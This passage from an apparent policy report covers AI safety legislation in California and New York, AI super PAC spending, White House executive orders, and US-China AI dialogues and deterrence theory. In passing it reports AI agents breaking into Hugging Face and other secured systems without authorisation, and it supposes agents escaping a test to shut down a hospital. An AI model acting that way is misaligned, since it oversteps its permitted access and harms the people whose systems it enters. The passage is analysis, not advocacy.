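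The next year, Wiener introduced SB 53, which mostly requires companies to disclose what they do about safety. Anthropic endorsed it and Newsom signed it. In New York, Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after its sponsors agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois also took up frontier safety in SB 315.

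| Measure | What it required | What bargaining removed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed September 2024) | A safety plan, a way to shut the model down, yearly outside audits, and reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or $500 million of damage | A new state agency, criminal penalties for false statements, and most penalties for carelessness that had not yet caused harm |
| SB 53, California (signed September 2025) | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, notice to the state of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million | Compared with SB 1047: the duty of care, the shutdown requirement and the audits |
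| RAISE Act, New York (signed December 2025) | As passed: a safety protocol, notice of incidents within 72 hours, and no release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences | The ban on release, and most of the fines (now up to $3 million for repeat offences) |

In both states, bargaining removed the duty to prevent a disaster and kept the duty to publish plans and report accidents. The remaining duties still have some value, because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework. Documents like Google's and Anthropic's are therefore now legally binding. But a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes and explains the change. The fines are also very small for companies of this size. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes.

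Opponents of state regulation have asked Washington to override it. In 2025 the administration and its allies in Congress tried twice to freeze state AI laws for ten years. The Senate rejected the first attempt by 99 votes to 1, and the second failed to get into the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order in December that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

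Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, argued that without a federal law, 300 million Americans have to live under rules they never consented to. He also thought that rules based on a small chance of existential disaster would stop experiments that could reveal how to make AI safer. He has a point about consent, since California's legislature in effect sets terms for the whole country. Congress could fix this by passing its own law, but the failed proposals would have suspended the states' rules for a decade without replacing them with federal ones. Lieu was willing to accept a federal override, but he said state laws could not be "replaced with nothing".

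### Counting wins in the midterm elections

Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Two networks of them fought over AI regulation in the November 2026 elections. NDTV Profit reports their spending and results, and *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes their aims and donors.

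| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stronger safeguards | Light federal rules that override state laws |
| Backers | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and others concerned about AI safety | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Spending | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races still uncalled |
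| Spending on the Bores primary | About $15 million for him | About $8 million against him |

The spending figures are uncertain. Stan cites an independent tracker's count of $79 million in AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races, well below the $117 million in the table. The larger totals may include money for other purposes, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida.

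Leading the Future seems to have done much better, but a win rate is weak evidence of influence because a donor can raise it by backing people who were going to win anyway. If a network backs 40 candidates who are certain to win and 8 who each have a 50% chance, it can expect to win 44 of the 48 races, or 92%, even if its money changes nothing.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most wins for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, came in races its candidates were favoured to win. They won all 74 of those races and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, a win rate of 91% overall but 56% in the races where money might have mattered. About half of Fairshake's spending backed losing candidates. White also found that most crypto and AI money combined backed losing candidates in competitive races.

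The AI networks mostly stayed out of close races in the general election. A week before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for Senate in South Carolina. Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", lost.

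To judge what the money achieved, one would need to know how much it changed a candidate's chance of winning and how differently the rival would have voted. The rival's views mattered in the June Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future spent heavily against Bores, and Public First spent nearly twice as much for him. Because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, Leading the Future kept a leading author of AI laws out of Congress without replacing him with an opponent of regulation.

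The network may have cared more about warning other politicians, because a legislator who sees a colleague lose after $8 million of attacks may decide not to write the next bill. But the attacks also lost it donations. NDTV Profit reports that the defeat mobilised AI safety advocates and angered many of OpenAI's employees, and that Brockman, the company's president, then withdrew a planned gift of $25 million. OpenAI's staff had used their bargaining power again, this time against his political donations. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

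Spending on candidates in safe seats can still be worthwhile, since a grateful congressman may take a donor's calls. But it doesn't guarantee loyalty, as Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, later came out in favour of state AI regulation. Leading the Future also has an easier task than Public First, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop one.

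Two of the winning candidates Public First backed could help shape AI legislation in Congress as well as vote on it. Wiener, who won a House seat in San Francisco, wants federal safety standards, independent checks and fines. The vetoed SB 1047 helped make him a national figure on AI. Manny Rutinel, who won a House seat in Colorado, was an architect of that state's AI law.

Public First is also partly an industry group. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to it, on condition that none of the money went into elections, and Amodei personally gave the super PAC $1 million. Wei and colleagues describe the classic theory of regulatory capture, in which established companies support strict rules to keep newcomers out. Anthropic's support for regulation fits that theory and a sincere concern about safety equally well, so it is more useful to look at the laws it has endorsed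 than at its motives. One of them, SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does little to keep newcomers out.

### Mythos and the White House

For more than a year, Trump's administration treated AI safety rules mainly as an obstacle to beating China. This changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. *Anthropic's Mythos throws White House AI strategy into 'chaos'* (Gokmen, 2026) relays a report that Vice President JD Vance was alarmed and told the heads of the leading AI companies, "We all need to work together on this." According to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned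 the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. By early May the White House was considering an executive order on government review of new models.

Trump was due to sign the order at a ceremony on 21 May. The night before and that morning, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, each phoned him. They argued that even a voluntary review would slow American companies in their competition with Chinese ones, and Trump cancelled the signing hours before the ceremony, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026). OpenAI, however, had supported the order. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, were surprised and unhappy.

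Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can choose to give the government access to a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and industry executives had wanted about two weeks. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found the two versions otherwise nearly identical. Lennett also notes that the May draft already ruled out compulsory licensing, although a source quoted by Tech Times credits Sacks with that clause. The phone calls therefore seem to have gained the companies a delay of 12 days and a shorter review.

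Ten days after that promise not to license AI models, the administration used export law to do something very similar. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two related models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. The department dropped its licence requirement on 30 June. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future ones and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic didn't do these things.

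OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Altman said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". An analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute had worried that the June order gave officials so much discretion that they could use it against companies they were fighting with. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the company's Pentagon contract.

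Commentators cited by The Week attributed the change of course to Mythos, new regulation abroad and Sacks's departure. The last reason is doubtful, because Sacks could still help to stop an order with a phone call after he had left. Mythos best explains the timing, and also why the June order covers only hacking and not biological weapons or loss of control. Bessent was responsible for the banking system and worried about attacks on it, so he had reason to act without accepting any theory about strong AI.

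Lobbyists had more influence once officials were writing the rules, as the shorter review period shows. Safety-minded groups had argued for government testing for years without persuading this administration, which took up the idea within weeks of seeing a dangerous model. This supports the Anthropic founders' claim that a leading laboratory could get governments to listen. But Anthropic got the government's attention by creating a model that frightened officials, and it then had to shut that model down for nearly three weeks.

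Public opinion was moving strongly against the industry but had less visible effect. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans in the same poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Much of this anger was about electricity bills and jobs rather than catastrophe. It may have encouraged Trump to be seen doing something about AI before the midterms, but it did not persuade him to accept binding rules.

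### The voluntary Accord

Senior officials met almost daily for months to discuss possible AI guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). On 29 September, five weeks before the elections, Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

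The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to let an outside auditor check it and to send the results to an independent committee of the board. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor and no standard method of testing. Each company can choose its own auditor, so two audits may not be comparable.

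Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a retreat from the June order because it relies on companies to police themselves, though the voluntary government reviews continued alongside it. The retreat came after the Hugging Face break-in, which is odd if dangerous capabilities drive policy. Perhaps the break-in frightened officials less than Mythos had because it did little damage. By September, opponents of regulation at the companies had also had several more months to make their case.

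Scott Kupor, who helps lead a new federal task force on AI, defended this approach. He told Curi that fixed rules would soon be out of date. He and other officials think that audits and direct reports to boards carry serious consequences under securities law. A director who has read a bad audit can no longer claim ignorance, and a listed company that hides one from investors risks a lawsuit. This is a real incentive, but securities law protects shareholders from misleading statements. It does not stop a company from taking a risk it has honestly disclosed, and most people an AI disaster could hurt own no shares in the company responsible.

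The White House made the promises more specific on 3 December, when officials met representatives of the six companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will monitor its models by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet. Trump announced the task force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report, so its advice is also due around the end of January. Trump has told it that innovation must not slow down.

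### Plans in the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describe the main proposals.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte, a Republican, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties | Require independent audits and incident reports; let the Commerce Secretary halt a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk" |
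| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, a Democrat | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down; let the Homeland Security Secretary order it after certain catastrophes |
| CLAIM Act | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Make developers liable when an AI causes harm by acts that would be illegal for a person |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Greg Casar, a Democrat | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists |

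The Sanders and Casar bill could cover AI systems that already exist. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to get into secured computer systems without permission. OpenAI's agents got into such systems without permission in July, and METR found in November that AI at Anthropic could speed up AI research.

Few of these proposals are likely to become law soon. Most need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both houses. Democrats also disagree among themselves about whether to license AI companies, charter them like banks or rely on lawsuits. National Law Review gives bipartisan bills the best chance, along with measures attached to a budget or defence bill that the president has to sign. It also expects attempts to override state laws to stall, which would leave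 the weakened laws of California and New York among the strictest rules that American laboratories face.

The new majority can investigate without the president's consent. Democratic leaders on House committees have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. The companies can refuse for now, but in January the same leaders will become committee chairs, with the power to subpoena documents and require executives to testify under oath.

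## China: unofficial dialogue and summit diplomacy

The five leading developers outside Congress's reach are all Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and Zhipu). Most of the methods that safety-minded groups use in Washington are unavailable in Beijing. China has no contested elections for a super PAC to spend on, and its courts don't overrule the Communist Party. Since 2017 a foreign non-profit has needed an official Chinese sponsor and a police registration before it can work on the mainland, and the law forbids it to fund political activity. Outsiders are left with talking to Chinese scientists whom officials listen to, or persuading their own government to talk to China's.

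### Who decides

The Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party under Xi Jinping, sets the direction. Several ministries and state institutes below it share the work.

| Body | Its part in AI policy | A recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo Standing Committee | Sets the direction | Xi spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the first time he had attended |
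| Foreign Ministry | Diplomacy | Its department for North America led the 2024 talks with the United States |
| Vice Premier He Lifeng's trade negotiators | Dealings with the US Treasury | They took on the AI talks in 2026 |
| Cyberspace Administration | Rules for online services | It registers chatbots before their public release |
| Ministry of State Security | Espionage and state security | It warned the public in March 2026 about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent |
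| TC260, a standards committee | Technical standards | It made the safety of agents one of six priorities for 2026 |
| CAICT, a state research institute | Studies and testing | It invites companies to register for safety evaluations |

Foreign governments can easily end up talking to the wrong part of this system. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that in 2024 the agencies that usually negotiate on AI only played a supporting role to the Foreign Ministry. Trade negotiators have since replaced the ministry. They meet their American counterparts often, which makes them a reliable channel, but an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai predicts that they will steer the talks towards export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that if no agency can evaluate models and follow up, the leaders'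 endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process".

Chinese companies have less room to resist the state than American ones. No Chinese laboratory could plausibly refuse the army and fight it in court, as Anthropic could with the Pentagon. The Party wants AI as a source of national strength, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that this seriously constrains individual companies and scientists. A foreigner who persuades the head of a Chinese laboratory therefore achieves less than one who persuades the head of an American laboratory.

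The word "safety" also causes trouble because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. China's official chatbot tests cover political content as well as dangerous abilities, so a chatbot that spoke honestly about the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square would fail. China Media Project calls key parts of the state's view of AI safety "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Chinese and Western experts can still agree about weapons, cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control, and the unofficial dialogues have mostly kept to these subjects.

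### Dialogues between scientists

Senior scientists are easier for foreigners to reach than officials, and the Party listens to some of them. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize), left Princeton for Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004. In 2024, Xi publicly answered a letter from him. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, chaired the expert committee that wrote China's 2019 principles for governing AI.

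In October 2023 Yao started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the group has met five times. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, signed the Beijing and Venice statements.

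| Session | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of the most capable models, and at least a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Proof from developers that their models will not cross the red lines, and an international body to set standards |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | International cooperation against misaligned AI |
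| London, 2026 | Action on the loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI |

The Beijing red lines are the most specific of these demands. Under them, no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. Nor should any AI help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out a seriously harmful cyberattack by itself, or deceive its makers about its ability to do any of these things. OpenAI's agents came close to crossing the red line on cyberattacks when they broke into Hugging Face, though they did little direct damage.

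IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice session, describes how the red lines might work. Each developer would have to show its own government that its systems will not cross them. An international body could later check how well governments enforce this, and countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. The plan is easier to accept because China wouldn't have to let American inspectors into its laboratories at the start, but it means trusting the Chinese government to examine Chinese companies honestly.

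Concordia AI, a small organisation based in Beijing, works on the same problems between the dialogues. A foreign charity could hardly do this work in China. Concordia AI reports on Chinese policy for foreign readers and brings foreign experts to China. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier AI, many of them from 11 research groups. According to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, in July 2026 the organisation updated a public platform that monitors risks from frontier models, after several models crossed an important threshold. At the World AI Conference that month, it ran a forum where Bengio and Xue spoke about self-improving AI.

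Constantin wanted to teach young researchers to take theoretical dangers seriously. IDAIS tries to do this with researchers who are already famous, so it can work faster, but they only advise the people in power.

### Whether officials listened

The organisers say the dialogues have influenced government policy. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), which announced the Venice statement, quotes a claim that many governments, "including China", have used IDAIS statements in writing policies and regulations. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says more cautiously that unofficial dialogues "have informed" later official negotiations. Neither claim identifies a regulation or treaty clause that the dialogues changed.

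Chinese officials were also worried before IDAIS existed. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for encouraging signs. In July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, for example, China's ambassador to the UN called for humanity to be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee, warned that reckless competition between countries would produce a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

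Even after two years of dialogue, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority for policy in late 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The think tank accepted that it could happen but thought it unlikely to happen soon. Constantin held a similar view in 2015, so Chinese officials and Western campaigners may disagree mostly about timing.

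There is better evidence that the dialogues influenced institutions than that they influenced laws. In February 2025 several Chinese universities and institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Yao and Xue helped create it. The association is a network of existing bodies with no power to regulate, and China remained outside the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which other governments had set up in November 2024. Beijing also has its own institute for AI safety, led by Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

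China's formal commitments are mostly voluntary, like the American Accord. It signed the declaration on AI risk at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised to test their models for dangers and set up safety teams. The standards committee TC260 has published three versions of a national AI Safety Governance Framework, the latest in 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that TC260 also plans standards for AI agents. These focus on everyday problems such as leaked data, but they include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

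Officials have moved faster when a product was already in use. After millions of people became interested in OpenClaw, the Ministry of State Security issued a guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a joke on the program's name. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* says the title drew more than a million views on one social network. Mythos similarly led officials in Washington to move faster.

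### From Woodside to Shenzhen

The official talks began when Joe Biden met Xi in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and they agreed to discuss the risks of AI. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally suspected a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. They had some reason to be suspicious, because the United States had been restricting China's supply of advanced chips since 2022.

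MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the choice of delegates for the talks' drift into politics and trade. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs gives a milder account, that both governments called the talks constructive and simply used them to air complaints. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI. No joint statement or project followed.

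The two governments reached a narrower agreement in Lima that November, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that wording, a general could keep the final decision and still rely on AI to tell him whether an attack was under way, so the agreement doesn't keep AI out of nuclear command, as people often say it does. MacCarthy and Schonander say that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought the policy sensible, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. Such a promise is easy to make and likely to last, but it doesn't show that either country would give up something it wanted.

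Sullivan urged Donald Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but they showed little interest. When Trump and Xi met in autumn 2025, Xi mentioned good prospects for cooperation on AI, but according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the American side did not acknowledge discussing it. This changed in April 2026 because of Anthropic's model Mythos. A Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access, and Dario Amodei refused. The next month, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start talks between their governments. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a protocol to keep the strongest models away from terrorists and other non-state groups.

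Bessent and He Lifeng led the first session in New York in September. It was the first official US-China meeting devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office, as Chen had expected in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026). Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei and Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared incident reporting in the same week. American officials had been discussing an emergency channel since before the May summit, so Amodei and Altman's speeches probably did not inspire Bessent's proposal.

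On the morning of his Washington summit with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI policy as it was, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the Department of Justice. The two governments nevertheless announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one uses "AI".

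The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's remote use of advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He said that people should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version would allow AI to act alone in minor actions.

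VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries the account by China's official news agency, in which Xi asks that AI always remain under human control. That account does not mention weapons. A Czech report, iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, says that Trump favoured at least minimal safeguards. When reporters asked what these would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

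### What the agreements leave open

| Agreement | Where it appears | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions, November 2024 | The White House's account of the Lima meeting | How far AI may advise the people who decide |
| A regular dialogue on AI, September 2026 | Both governments' summaries | Which experts take part, and whether they can commit their governments to anything |
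| A channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Both governments' summaries | Which incidents count, how soon to report them, and who answers |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's television interview | What counts as a major action or as involvement, and how to check |

The definition of involvement matters most in war, when there is little time. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target, for example, is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies. Commanders under pressure might then come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

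The incident channel is the most practical of the four, because an AI accident could look like an attack. If American agents escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing would want to know quickly whether anyone had ordered it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution used a hospital as an example when he told VOA what the channel should cover. The consultant Paul Triolo would set a lower threshold and include any agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without authorisation.

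Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law requiring this. OpenAI took more than a week to admit the Hugging Face break-in. Until it did, the White House might not have been able to tell Beijing what had happened, even with a reliable telephone line.

Supporters of the talks disagree about how much more the talks should try to achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to exchange methods of testing and controlling models, without bargaining or discussing chips. Chris McGuire, a former Biden White House official, has argued for agreements that would limit China's development of AI and, modestly, America's. He also said after the September summit that its results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. The plan for the dialogue that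 Bessent described on 10 November was closer to an exchange of methods. Such an exchange could help both countries detect dangerous models, but nothing agreed so far slows the development of stronger ones.

The governments have an early chance to fill in the details, because Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade may leave little time for AI, because the two countries' tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027 and China has threatened to retaliate for the new chip limits.

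### Whether talk of a race creates one

The two countries could agree to limit development much more easily if they were not racing, and some researchers think talk of a race is part of the problem. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and his colleague Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that such talk is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it makes governments insecure and less willing to cooperate or take precautions.

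Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing would be a mistake even for a selfish state. They define a racer as a state whose main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a state usually assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate the world, that its own security depends on who controls AGI first, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. In this view, each state faces a prisoner's dilemma like the one laboratories face. Its payoff is 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does.

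Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that this leaves out the damage a race does to the winner. Racers give up some safety for speed, which makes AI more likely to escape human control. A frightened rival might also start a war to stop the leader. They conclude that racing could make sense against an opponent certain to race, but that no opponent is certain to. They add that a state's own behaviour affects what its opponent does.

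To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that the added risk of catastrophe harms each state by 1.5 units if one of them races and by 2.5 if both do.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 |
| Race | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

Holding back is now the better reply to a rival that holds back, and racing is still the better reply to one that races. If q is the chance that the rival races, racing pays when

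2.5(1 − q) − 0.5q > 3(1 − q) − 1.5q, which means q > 1/3.

If two states each see a 20% chance that the other will race, both will hold back. If speeches about winning the race raise both estimates to 40%, both will race and end up worse off, even though neither state's goals have changed. If racing does less harm, the original dilemma returns. Anyone who thinks that a race adds little danger, or that living under a victorious rival would be as bad as a catastrophe, has no reason to accept the conclusion.

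The argument therefore depends heavily on what China is doing. Sullivan thinks its leaders are less convinced than Americans that AGI is near or would be decisive. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, says they see several races and care most about spreading AI through factories and the rest of the economy. Company valuations are consistent with this. The Los Angeles Times reported in May that OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion and leading listed Chinese AI companies about $20 billion each. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said many people in Washington still wonder whether China has a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

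Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is behind by choice. Chinese laboratories say openly that they lack computing power, and some of their leaders fear that they will never catch up, which suggests they would go faster if they could. DeepSeek has always said that it wants to build AGI. Both accounts could be true if ambitious companies are working under a government with other priorities. In that case the government might accept limits that its companies would not choose, but it might also change its priorities if it came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

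American supporters of racing draw the opposite lesson from China's weakness and argue that the United States should use its lead. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Amodei wants to slow down, but he says American companies can do so only by as much as they are ahead, so he also wants to widen their lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

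Qian thinks the worry is more psychological than technical. Chinese models have stayed months behind on general measures of ability, but people keep finding other signs that China is winning. They cite its electricity supply, though advanced chips are the scarcer input. They also cite its returning scientists, though 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025. If no lead ever feels safe, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against slowing down. This is a good reply to people who reject even a short delay, but a weaker one to Amodei, who wants a slowdown that would probably outlast the current lead.

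### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that can neither trust its rival nor be sure of beating it might threaten to wreck the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system based on such threats, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks advises xAI, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

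Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country that builds superintelligence could dominate all the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project, and data centres are large, fragile targets. A rival could secretly degrade a training run, attack the computers through the internet or, as a last resort, bomb the building. If every major power knows this, none should try to seize sole control of superintelligence, because the attempt would provoke an attack. They think the major powers are already close to this position. To keep it stable, they want states to announce in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

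The proposal assumes that states will compete over AI but is meant to stop any of them from winning outright, so it doesn't fully fit either side of the argument about racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves allow that carefully designed deterrence might be better than a race.

MAIM's main weakness is that a state would have to attack on a guess. In nuclear deterrence, one side threatens to retaliate after the other has launched its missiles, and a launch is easy to detect. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before its rival succeeds, and the evidence it needs is on computers inside a guarded building. Even METR needed weeks of inside access to judge Anthropic's progress, and a foreign spy would usually see far less. Hendrycks and colleagues list surveillance of rival projects and the choice of thresholds among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which have no clear test of success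 and can get new complications from each attempted solution.

Mistakes would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is making a real bid for dominance, and that spies detect 80% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of ordinary years. An alarm would be correct only about 30% of the time (0.04 ÷ 0.135), so a state that acted on every alarm would usually be bombing or hacking a normal research programme. The victim might well treat this as the start of a war. A state that waited for better evidence would make fewer mistakes but might act too late, especially if AI had begun to improve itself quickly.

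The threat of sabotage also gives each country a reason to hide or bury its data centres, which would make other countries' guesses less accurate. Openness would reduce false alarms but show an attacker where to strike. Washington and Beijing have not yet agreed on what counts as an incident, and the system would also require them to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance.

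## Britain and other middle powers

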